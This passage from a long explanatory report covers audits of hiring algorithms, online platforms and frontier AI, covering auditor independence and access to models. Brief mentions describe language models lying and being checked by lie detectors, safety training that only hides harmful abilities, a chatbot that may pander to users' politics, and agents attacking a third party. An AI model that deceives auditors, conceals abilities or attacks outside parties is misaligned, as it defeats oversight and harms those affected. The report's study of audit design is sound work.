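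Some auditors drew firm conclusions from incomplete data. One declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

The law requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records of real applicants, but allows test data when there are too few real records. Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% didn't make the source clear. Two audits could not have shown how the tool treats people, because one used applicants' scores that the auditor produced with a random-number function and the other used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

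Historical data have a different problem, because auditors may pool records from several employers. An employer can then post an audit that includes little of its own hiring data, or none if it has never used the tool before. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that appeared to share some underlying results, and readers couldn't tell how much of the data came from each company.

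Pooling can also hide bias within a single tool. The economist Sarah Bana gave an example to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*: a model might favour one group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it would look like this:

| | Black applicants who advance | White applicants who advance | Impact ratio of the less-selected group |
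|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance jobs | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Something close to this happened at pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, even after a statistical correction for making hundreds of comparisons. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that disadvantaged them by federal standards.

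These records run from 2018 to 2022, before the New York law took effect, and race is missing for about 60% of applicants, so the exact percentages have much the same uncertainty as those in the city's audits. But the effect of pooling does not depend on the exact percentages. Federal guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job, and an audit that averages across jobs can miss discrimination in a particular job.

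### Employers that published nothing

In the law's first months, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The 95% of employers with no report on their websites did not necessarily all break the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report somewhere hard to find, or may have had an audit done and withheld the results. Someone without legal powers of investigation cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could therefore measure how many employers complied, but not how many failed to.

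The law also gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 is useful evidence for a discrimination claim, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published one. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer could in theory pay at most $547,500 a year for breaking Local Law 144, and note that discrimination cases can cost much more.

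This may explain why the early reports looked so favourable. Gerchick and colleagues summarise the study as finding that 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. This differs less from their own 53% than it seems, because the reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so having 4% below 0.8 still means roughly one low ratio per report. But if employers with poor results withheld them, neither set of audits is a fair sample of the tools in use.

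Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work*. Interviewees said industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also had great trouble getting data. The law puts its duties on the employer, largely because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction, but the vendor usually holds the records and runs the model. Some auditors wanted to help clients fix biased tools, but the law required only a report.

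Some of the *Auditing Work* researchers had commented on the draft rules, and two of Gerchick's team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither group was a neutral observer of the law. Gerchick and colleagues published their data and code, so others can check the counts. Both *Auditing Work* and *Null Compliance* describe the law's first six months, when auditors and employers were still working out what it meant.

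Later evidence shows little improvement. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 audit to follow only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool must have it audited every year. For 86% of the audits, they couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. Mayuga also said that it had not received a significant number of complaints, and described its approach as "education-first" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

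A low number of complaints is reassuring only if applicants know when a tool has rejected them and can easily report it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question.

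The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

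Nobody has ruled on the 17, and some may turn out to be lawful. But the comparison probably understates the problem, because the 32 names came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was checking the most compliant employers in the city and didn't check the many that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to find any because it relied on complaints that were being misdirected. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out these audits, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff and consult the technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations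 without them, or to investigate the 17 cases fully.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over around the start of 2026. It also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The briefing lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In a speech shortly before an October hearing at the City Council, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, The Chief reports in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

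The department can act without waiting for complaints. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026) describes citywide inspections and compliance notices to more than 270 businesses in one week in February, but the target was exploitative employment agencies, not hiring software. There appears to be no publicly reported penalty under Local Law 144 from 2026. In August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still warning employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

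### Which faults belong to the law

Most of the problems with New York's law came from choices its drafters could have made differently, so its poor audits and weak enforcement don't show that audits can't work. The drafters let employers decide whether the law applied to them, allowed pooled and invented data, and measured scores at the median regardless of the cutoff employers used. Above all, they attached no consequence to an audit's result, so the law required a finding but no change to the system.

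The pymetrics study is the best evidence that a more demanding audit can detect what New York's audits miss. Bommasani and colleagues used the same basic ratio as the city's auditors, but they had the vendor's full records and could examine each position separately. Their agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. But finding a disparity doesn't remove it, and few vendors choose to cooperate as pymetrics did.

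Better drafting wouldn't fix other problems. A city can't force applicants to state their race, so some data will always be missing. Some groups have so few applicants that, with data missing for just a handful of people, their true ratio could be almost anything, and the law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An audit of one tool also doesn't cover what recruiters do with its scores. An auditor with any latitude can choose the data that give the most flattering result, and tighter rules would reduce that latitude but couldn't eliminate it.

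The impact ratio also measures only part of what makes a hiring tool fair. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group and pass any four-fifths test, even though it turned away qualified people at random. An auditor has to compare a tool's scores with how people later perform at work to find out whether it identifies people who can do the job, which the city doesn't require.

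The law may also have done more good than the record shows. Some employers may have dropped a tool after a bad draft audit. They would have had nothing to post, and from outside would have looked just like employers that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. The available evidence establishes that the law produced documents and some compliance, but not that it changed how the tools behave.

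### Proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. Several would make audits easier to find and compare: a public repository run by the enforcing agency, a ban on overwriting old reports, and a standard machine-readable format that identifies the version of the tool. Others would improve the testing by giving auditors deeper access to the system and having them cover characteristics such as disability and age, explain how they combined their data, and measure disparities at the score thresholds employers actually use.

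They would also report a range for each ratio, and the selection rate among applicants of unknown race or sex, which can narrow the range. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example knows that 20 of the 50 unknown applicants advanced. The women's figures could then be missing at most 30 rejected women or 20 successful ones. With the men's rate still held at 0.5, the ratio lies between 0.62 and 1.0, rather than between 0.53 and 1.2. The retailer would already have this number, so collecting it would cost almost nothing.

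The remaining proposals cover what happens after testing. Published guidelines would govern when an auditor may declare that a tool has passed, and employers would have to disclose who reviewed the results and how they decide on changes. Employers would also have to register a compliant audit before using a tool, and the agency would visibly penalise those that didn't. Registration would remove much of the null compliance problem, because using a tool without a registered audit would clearly break the law, but only if the law also stopped employers from deciding for themselves that it doesn't cover them.

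Gerchick and colleagues accept that all ten measures together would probably not be enough. Most of the measures would let outsiders see more but wouldn't require anyone to fix a biased tool. *Auditing Work* likewise calls for clearer definitions, clearer metrics and more accountability.

Other states have not copied New York's audit requirement. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, Cunningham and Witt report. Illinois therefore has the standard that New York lacks, but it does not require audits to check whether employers meet it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, drew on New York's but requires written notices instead of an audit. Courts there may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

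## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

New York's law requires an independent auditor, but the employer or vendor hires the auditor. In AI and elsewhere, the audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can pick another firm next year, so an auditor that reports a serious fault risks losing the client. Even if every auditor reports honestly, a company can pick the one whose past reports were mildest, and that auditor's next report will probably be mild too.

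One possible result is audit-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", in which a weak or narrow audit makes a company or its system look better checked than it is. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that inadequate audits can give the public false assurance. The New York audit that used randomly generated scores could mislead a job applicant in this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

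### A trial with factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether hiring arrangements change what auditors report comes from Indian factories. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures air and water pollutants three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards that AI proposals often include. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

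The safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

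- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

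Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with about 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

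Across all pollutants, 56% of backcheck readings at these plants were within the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

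The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, probably because the regulator was much harsher on large violations than on small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. An honest report therefore posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants, and those were the plants that cut their pollution, though many still exceeded the limit.

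The size of the effect is uncertain. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They very tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

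Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors with plants, so neither plants nor officials can choose the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL reports no measurement of how the statewide version affected pollution.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor hired by the company it audits has the same conflict of interest whether that company runs a textile mill or a chatbot. Duflo and colleagues said in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor. The comparison is weaker when it comes to measurement. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later, sample the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre, but there is no such unit for checking a claim that a model is unlikely to deceive its users.

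Hiring tools are the closest match because a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio. New York could charge employers a flat fee, assign auditors at random and have another firm redo one audit in five from the raw records. The repeat audits would catch invented data, but they wouldn't reveal the race of applicants who chose not to state it.

Auditors could also repeat some tests of frontier models. If a developer kept a frozen copy of the version under audit, a second team could test that copy's filters with the same dangerous requests. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer's plans for handling a runaway agent are adequate. Paying them to match a backchecker would then reward them for guessing the backchecker's opinion.

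In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, and each visit took an auditor about a day. By contrast, there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an auditor could spend months learning how one of them works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A random draw from two or three qualified firms would add little independence, but paying the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool would still help, because the developer could no longer reward a favourable report.

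### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes audits compulsory but lets companies hire their own auditors. Article 37 requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. The auditors check whether companies meet duties such as explaining how recommendation algorithms work, protecting minors, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks" like the spread of illegal content. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT joined the list of very large search engines in August 2026.

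The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). For each obligation, an auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion, or can decline to conclude. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits.

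| Opinions on individual obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A service can receive a negative overall opinion even if it meets most of its obligations. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion.

The fall in negative opinions may reflect real improvement, but KPMG sells these audits, and the figures apparently leave out the obligations on which auditors declined to conclude, since the three categories add up to 100%. Declining to conclude instead of giving a negative opinion would therefore make the results look better. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before.

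Auditors often declined to conclude on the most important obligations. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, advises them in many cases to give no opinion where the European Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. For this reason, auditors in the first round gave no conclusion on important risk-management duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis for this in Article 37 of the DSA and points out that an active investigation makes an independent check more useful.

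Holznagel also found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, so it copied out each obligation and added Meta's definitions where Meta had any. The law requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that users' choice of this feed didn't persist on Facebook and Instagram, but EY's report didn't mention the problem. In its YouTube audit, EY said it offered no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in audits of other platforms.

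Auditors could also test the same obligation in very different ways. Platforms must not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four first-round reports and found that, for Meta, EY treated the age a user had typed in as reasonable certainty. For YouTube, EY said it had checked that the service sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figure. EY gave both companies positive conclusions.

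KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it couldn't get enough evidence to establish whether users' settings had properly altered their recommendations throughout the year. TikTok received a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues suspect that clients fared worse when an auditor admitted a limitation than when it claimed success without support. Four reports are weak evidence of a pattern, and the confidential versions may describe better tests. They propose that auditors simulate users. For the advertising rule, an auditor could create matching accounts for a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old, have them watch the same videos and compare the advertisements they receive.

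X, formerly Twitter, shows how easily a company can replace a critical auditor. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry guidance and gave negative opinions on X's management of systemic risks. Among other faults, FTI found that X had not considered whether limiting the reach of borderline posts, instead of removing them, might create risks as well as reduce them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. By KPMG's count, BDO's report contains no negative opinions on individual obligations, although its overall opinion was negative because of the investigations.

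X may have had other reasons to switch, and changing auditors is legal. Some European audit rules require it, to stop auditors getting too close to their clients. But Albert found that only two of the 19 services changed auditors between rounds, so X's decision wasn't routine.

Few platforms appear to have changed much because of an audit. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Pornhub's auditor, FTI, has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, and Pornhub has again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Pornhub argues that age checks would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument but can't compel the company to act.

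The regulator's own guidance had a more visible effect. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them in their risk assessments. Snapchat, for example, added to its assessment the risk that criminals recruit children through its service. KPMG found some improvements between the audit rounds, including no more negative opinions on recommender systems. But 43% of the second-round reports were negative on whether platforms notify people promptly of moderation decisions and tell them how to appeal.

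Most of this evidence concerns documents and compliance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three years of the platforms' risk assessments and concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their present form. None of these studies measured whether a recommendation algorithm now shows people harmful material less often.

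### Private verifiers and government evaluators

Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets*. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fell short.

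Independent verification organisations, which the non-profit Fathom promotes, would apply much the same idea to AI. In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary version that would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but it did not pass that year.

| | Who picks the checker | Who usually pays | What keeps the checker honest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
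| Company-hired auditor | The company | The company | Professional rules and reputation | The company can switch to a milder firm |
| Licensed private verifier | The company, from an approved list | The company | The threat of losing its licence | Verifiers may compete on leniency |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Courts, legislators and the press | Too few experts, and political pressure |

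Licensing works only if the government can tell good verifiers from lenient ones. It could judge how well they prevent common harms by counting incidents among each verifier's clients, but it can't wait for a rare catastrophe to find out who was lenient, and a lenient verifier might look excellent for years. The government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself, so it would need to hire many of the experts that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

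The main American proposals for frontier AI rely more on government. All three federal proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). California and New York have passed laws that rely on disclosure.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of outside checkers |
|---|---|---|
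| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Proposed | Evaluations under the new regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Proposed | The regulator would have to approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside the companies |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Developers must describe how they approach third-party assessment, but needn't commission any |
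| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Developers must disclose their safety plans, but needn't hire an auditor |

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, so it leaves open what an evaluator would measure a company against. The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with the conflict of interest, because its evaluators work for the government and a developer can't dismiss them. California nearly required audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Developers have promised to engage auditors under the White House Accord, but the companies hire these auditors themselves.

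### The case for compulsory verification

A standard reason for regulation is that a contract between a developer and its customers can't protect people who never signed it. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI tested them.

Supporters must also show that publishing information isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to keep many safety details confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. For example, a full description of how a filter recognises requests for help with a bioweapon would make it easier to evade. The developer can vouch for its own filter, but it gains from a favourable verdict, so readers can't tell whether its assurance is true.

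Someone else therefore has to examine the secret material. Developers worry about leaks, with good reason, since a stolen model could do more damage than a poor audit. But companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they pay to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse some material and pass on only its conclusions. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks but would make the auditor's work slower and harder for others to check.

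The strongest practical objection is the shortage of competent auditors. If audits suddenly became mandatory, developers would probably turn to the large accounting firms, whose methods suit financial controls better than algorithms, as the European audits show. Brundage and colleagues propose that specialist firms form consortia, and a law could at first cover only the few most advanced developers. Higher pay would probably attract more auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the better-paid system than it could use.

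Models also change faster than an audit cycle. A law could adopt the event-triggered checks and expiring findings that Brundage and colleagues propose, but more frequent checks would require more auditors and worsen the shortage.

Without a legal requirement, insurers could still encourage audits by refusing to cover unaudited developers, and public bodies could refuse to buy from them. Brundage and colleagues recommend both kinds of pressure. But the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and without a legal duty that puts the same burden on all developers, a careful one that delays a release for an audit may lose customers to one that doesn't.

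The last step, acting on the findings, is the weakest. Verification protects people only if a bad finding leads somebody to change the system. In Gujarat the regulator could close a plant, and only the plants with the most to fear from it cleaned up. FTI had no such power over X or Pornhub. A compulsory audit without consequences may even do harm if customers trust a system more because it was audited. Auditors can reduce that risk by stating prominently what they didn't test, but few YouTube users will ever open the long report that contains EY's disclaimer about algorithms.

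Replacing private auditors with officials does not remove the danger of capture, in which auditors come to serve the party they are supposed to check. An evaluator may hope for a job at the developer, and a government may want its national champion to win. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for new ways of paying auditors.

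The argument therefore supports requiring companies to accept an auditor they didn't choose, and having a regulator that acts on what the auditor finds. New York City and the EU require companies to hire an auditor but let them choose it, and the results so far give little reason to copy those rules.

### Accrediting the auditors

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, examine whether audit firms are competent and impartial, and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies, for instance on what an audit team must know about AI.

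This type of certificate covers an organisation's management, not the behaviour of a particular model. A vendor could have a sound procedure for reviewing bias, follow it and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 also doesn't show that a firm can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

Brundage and colleagues want a separate accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and specialisms. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The board decides who may audit, investigates poor work and imposes fines. The Act still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. It also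 doesn't require them to change audit firms periodically, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this.

Auditors have reasons to want stricter rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Gujarat certified its auditors, but a firm that skipped the measurements could still charge less than one that took them. An accreditation body for AI auditors could repeat a sample of each firm's tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did, and withdraw approval from firms whose results it couldn't reproduce.

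## Auditability: what an outsider must be able to see

An AI system is auditable if an outsider can establish from the system and its records what it did and why. Even an auditor whom the company can't choose or dismiss depends on which records exist and how many of them the company must show. If a retailer deletes its applicants' scores every month, no auditor can later establish why its hiring tool rejected one of them. People easily confuse auditability with transparency, which means making information public, and with explainability, which means that a person can follow how the system gets from an input to an output. A system can have any one of these without the other two.

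COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is explainable but not transparent. Rost found that it and other sentencing tools were simple enough to audit, but that trade-secret claims kept outsiders from doing so. COMPAS predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check the method but let judges keep using the scores, with written warnings about their limits, as long as a score did not determine the sentence. Journalists at ProPublica established from the program's overall record that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, but a single defendant still can't audit the score the judge receives.

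Suppose a developer publishes the code and weights of a large neural network that scores loan applications, but the bank using it keeps no record of the inputs or of which version it ran. A rejected borrower's lawyer could download the whole program and still be unable to reconstruct the decision. Nobody can follow the network's millions of calculations either, so the system is transparent but neither auditable nor explainable.

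A bank's fraud-detection network can be auditable even if the bank publishes nothing about it and nobody can explain its inner workings. For example, the bank could store every transaction with the network's version, its score and any staff decision to overrule it, and let an examiner rerun old cases in a locked room. The examiner could then change one detail, such as the country a payment came from, and see whether the network still blocks the payment.

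### What each kind of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) examines in detail how an auditor's access limits what an audit can find. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly been limited to sending queries and reading the answers.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
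|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The system's answers to chosen inputs | Does the chatbot give dangerous advice when asked in these 5,000 ways? | Would it do so if asked in some other way? |
| Model internals ("white-box") | The weights, the activity inside the network, and the ability to retrain it | Did safety training remove a dangerous ability or only hide it? | Which version do customers use, and for what? |
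| Documents, data and staff ("outside-the-box") | Code, training data, internal test results, deployment details, help from engineers | Did the company know about a fault, and what did it do? | Does the model behave as the documents describe? |

A single bad answer proves that a fault exists, but queries can't prove that a system has no faults. Queries also test the whole product at once, so if a chatbot refuses to help with a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter caught the request. The difference matters if the company later sells the model without the filter.

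An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for failures methodically instead of guessing at inputs. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few new examples, which in several experiments brought back harmful abilities that safety training appeared to have removed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor could collect suspicious answers by querying it. The internals might show whether the network represents users as conservative or liberal, and if it doesn't, it can hardly be adjusting its answers to their politics. Methods for reading a network this way are still imperfect, so for now the example is more a reason to grant access than a finished test.

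"Grey-box" access lies in between, but the term has two meanings. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a language model gives each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out how to investigate an AI system after an incident, uses it for access to the records around the model (logs, prompts, connected documents and traces of an agent's actions) without the model's weights. In that paper, the typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys somebody else's model, and the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after the fact. The regulator may start with the least evidence despite having the most authority, and needs the model owner's cooperation to see more.

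*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that although a developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss.

How much of this an auditor needs is disputed. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its planned AI law, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because queries give evidence about the actual system, whereas a document may describe something else. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

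### Measuring the value of access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested some of this argument experimentally. They built miniature audits to which they already knew the right answer, then varied how much of the model's internals an automated auditor saw, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor's own analytical model was.

One audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers trained for the purpose. Seeing the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's model was reasonably large. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs, which supports Google's argument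 on this kind of question.

An auditor that saw only final predictions did no better than chance when it instead had to judge whether the developer had reported the model's real response, however many queries it made. Each prediction was plausible, and nothing in it showed whether it was the model's response to that query. Access to the model's internals raised the score to roughly 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

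For the last task, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies told by four openly available language models. An auditor with 3,000 conversations and no access to the internals scored 0.90 on the same scale, slightly below the 0.92 scored by an auditor with 100 conversations and access to a single internal layer. An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 conversations scored 0.98. But detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and more access or data sometimes made them worse.

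The exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model, because the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and a better method might extract more from the same access. Still, the contrast between the tasks suggests that the access a law requires should depend on the question being audited. New York City could improve its bias audits a good deal by giving auditors raw data from each employer, even without access to the models, though no kind of access would reveal the race of applicants who didn't state it. A regulator that doubts a developer's honesty should ask for the model's internals.

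An auditor also needs time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat it as a separate part of access, along with the model and information about it. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that could fill the gap:

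- queries and minimal information, for minor updates and low-risk models
- a partial view of the internals and substantial information, for large jumps in ability
- full access to the model and comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release depends on the result

These levels describe what an evaluator receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence a reader should have in the findings.

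### What a clean test result proves

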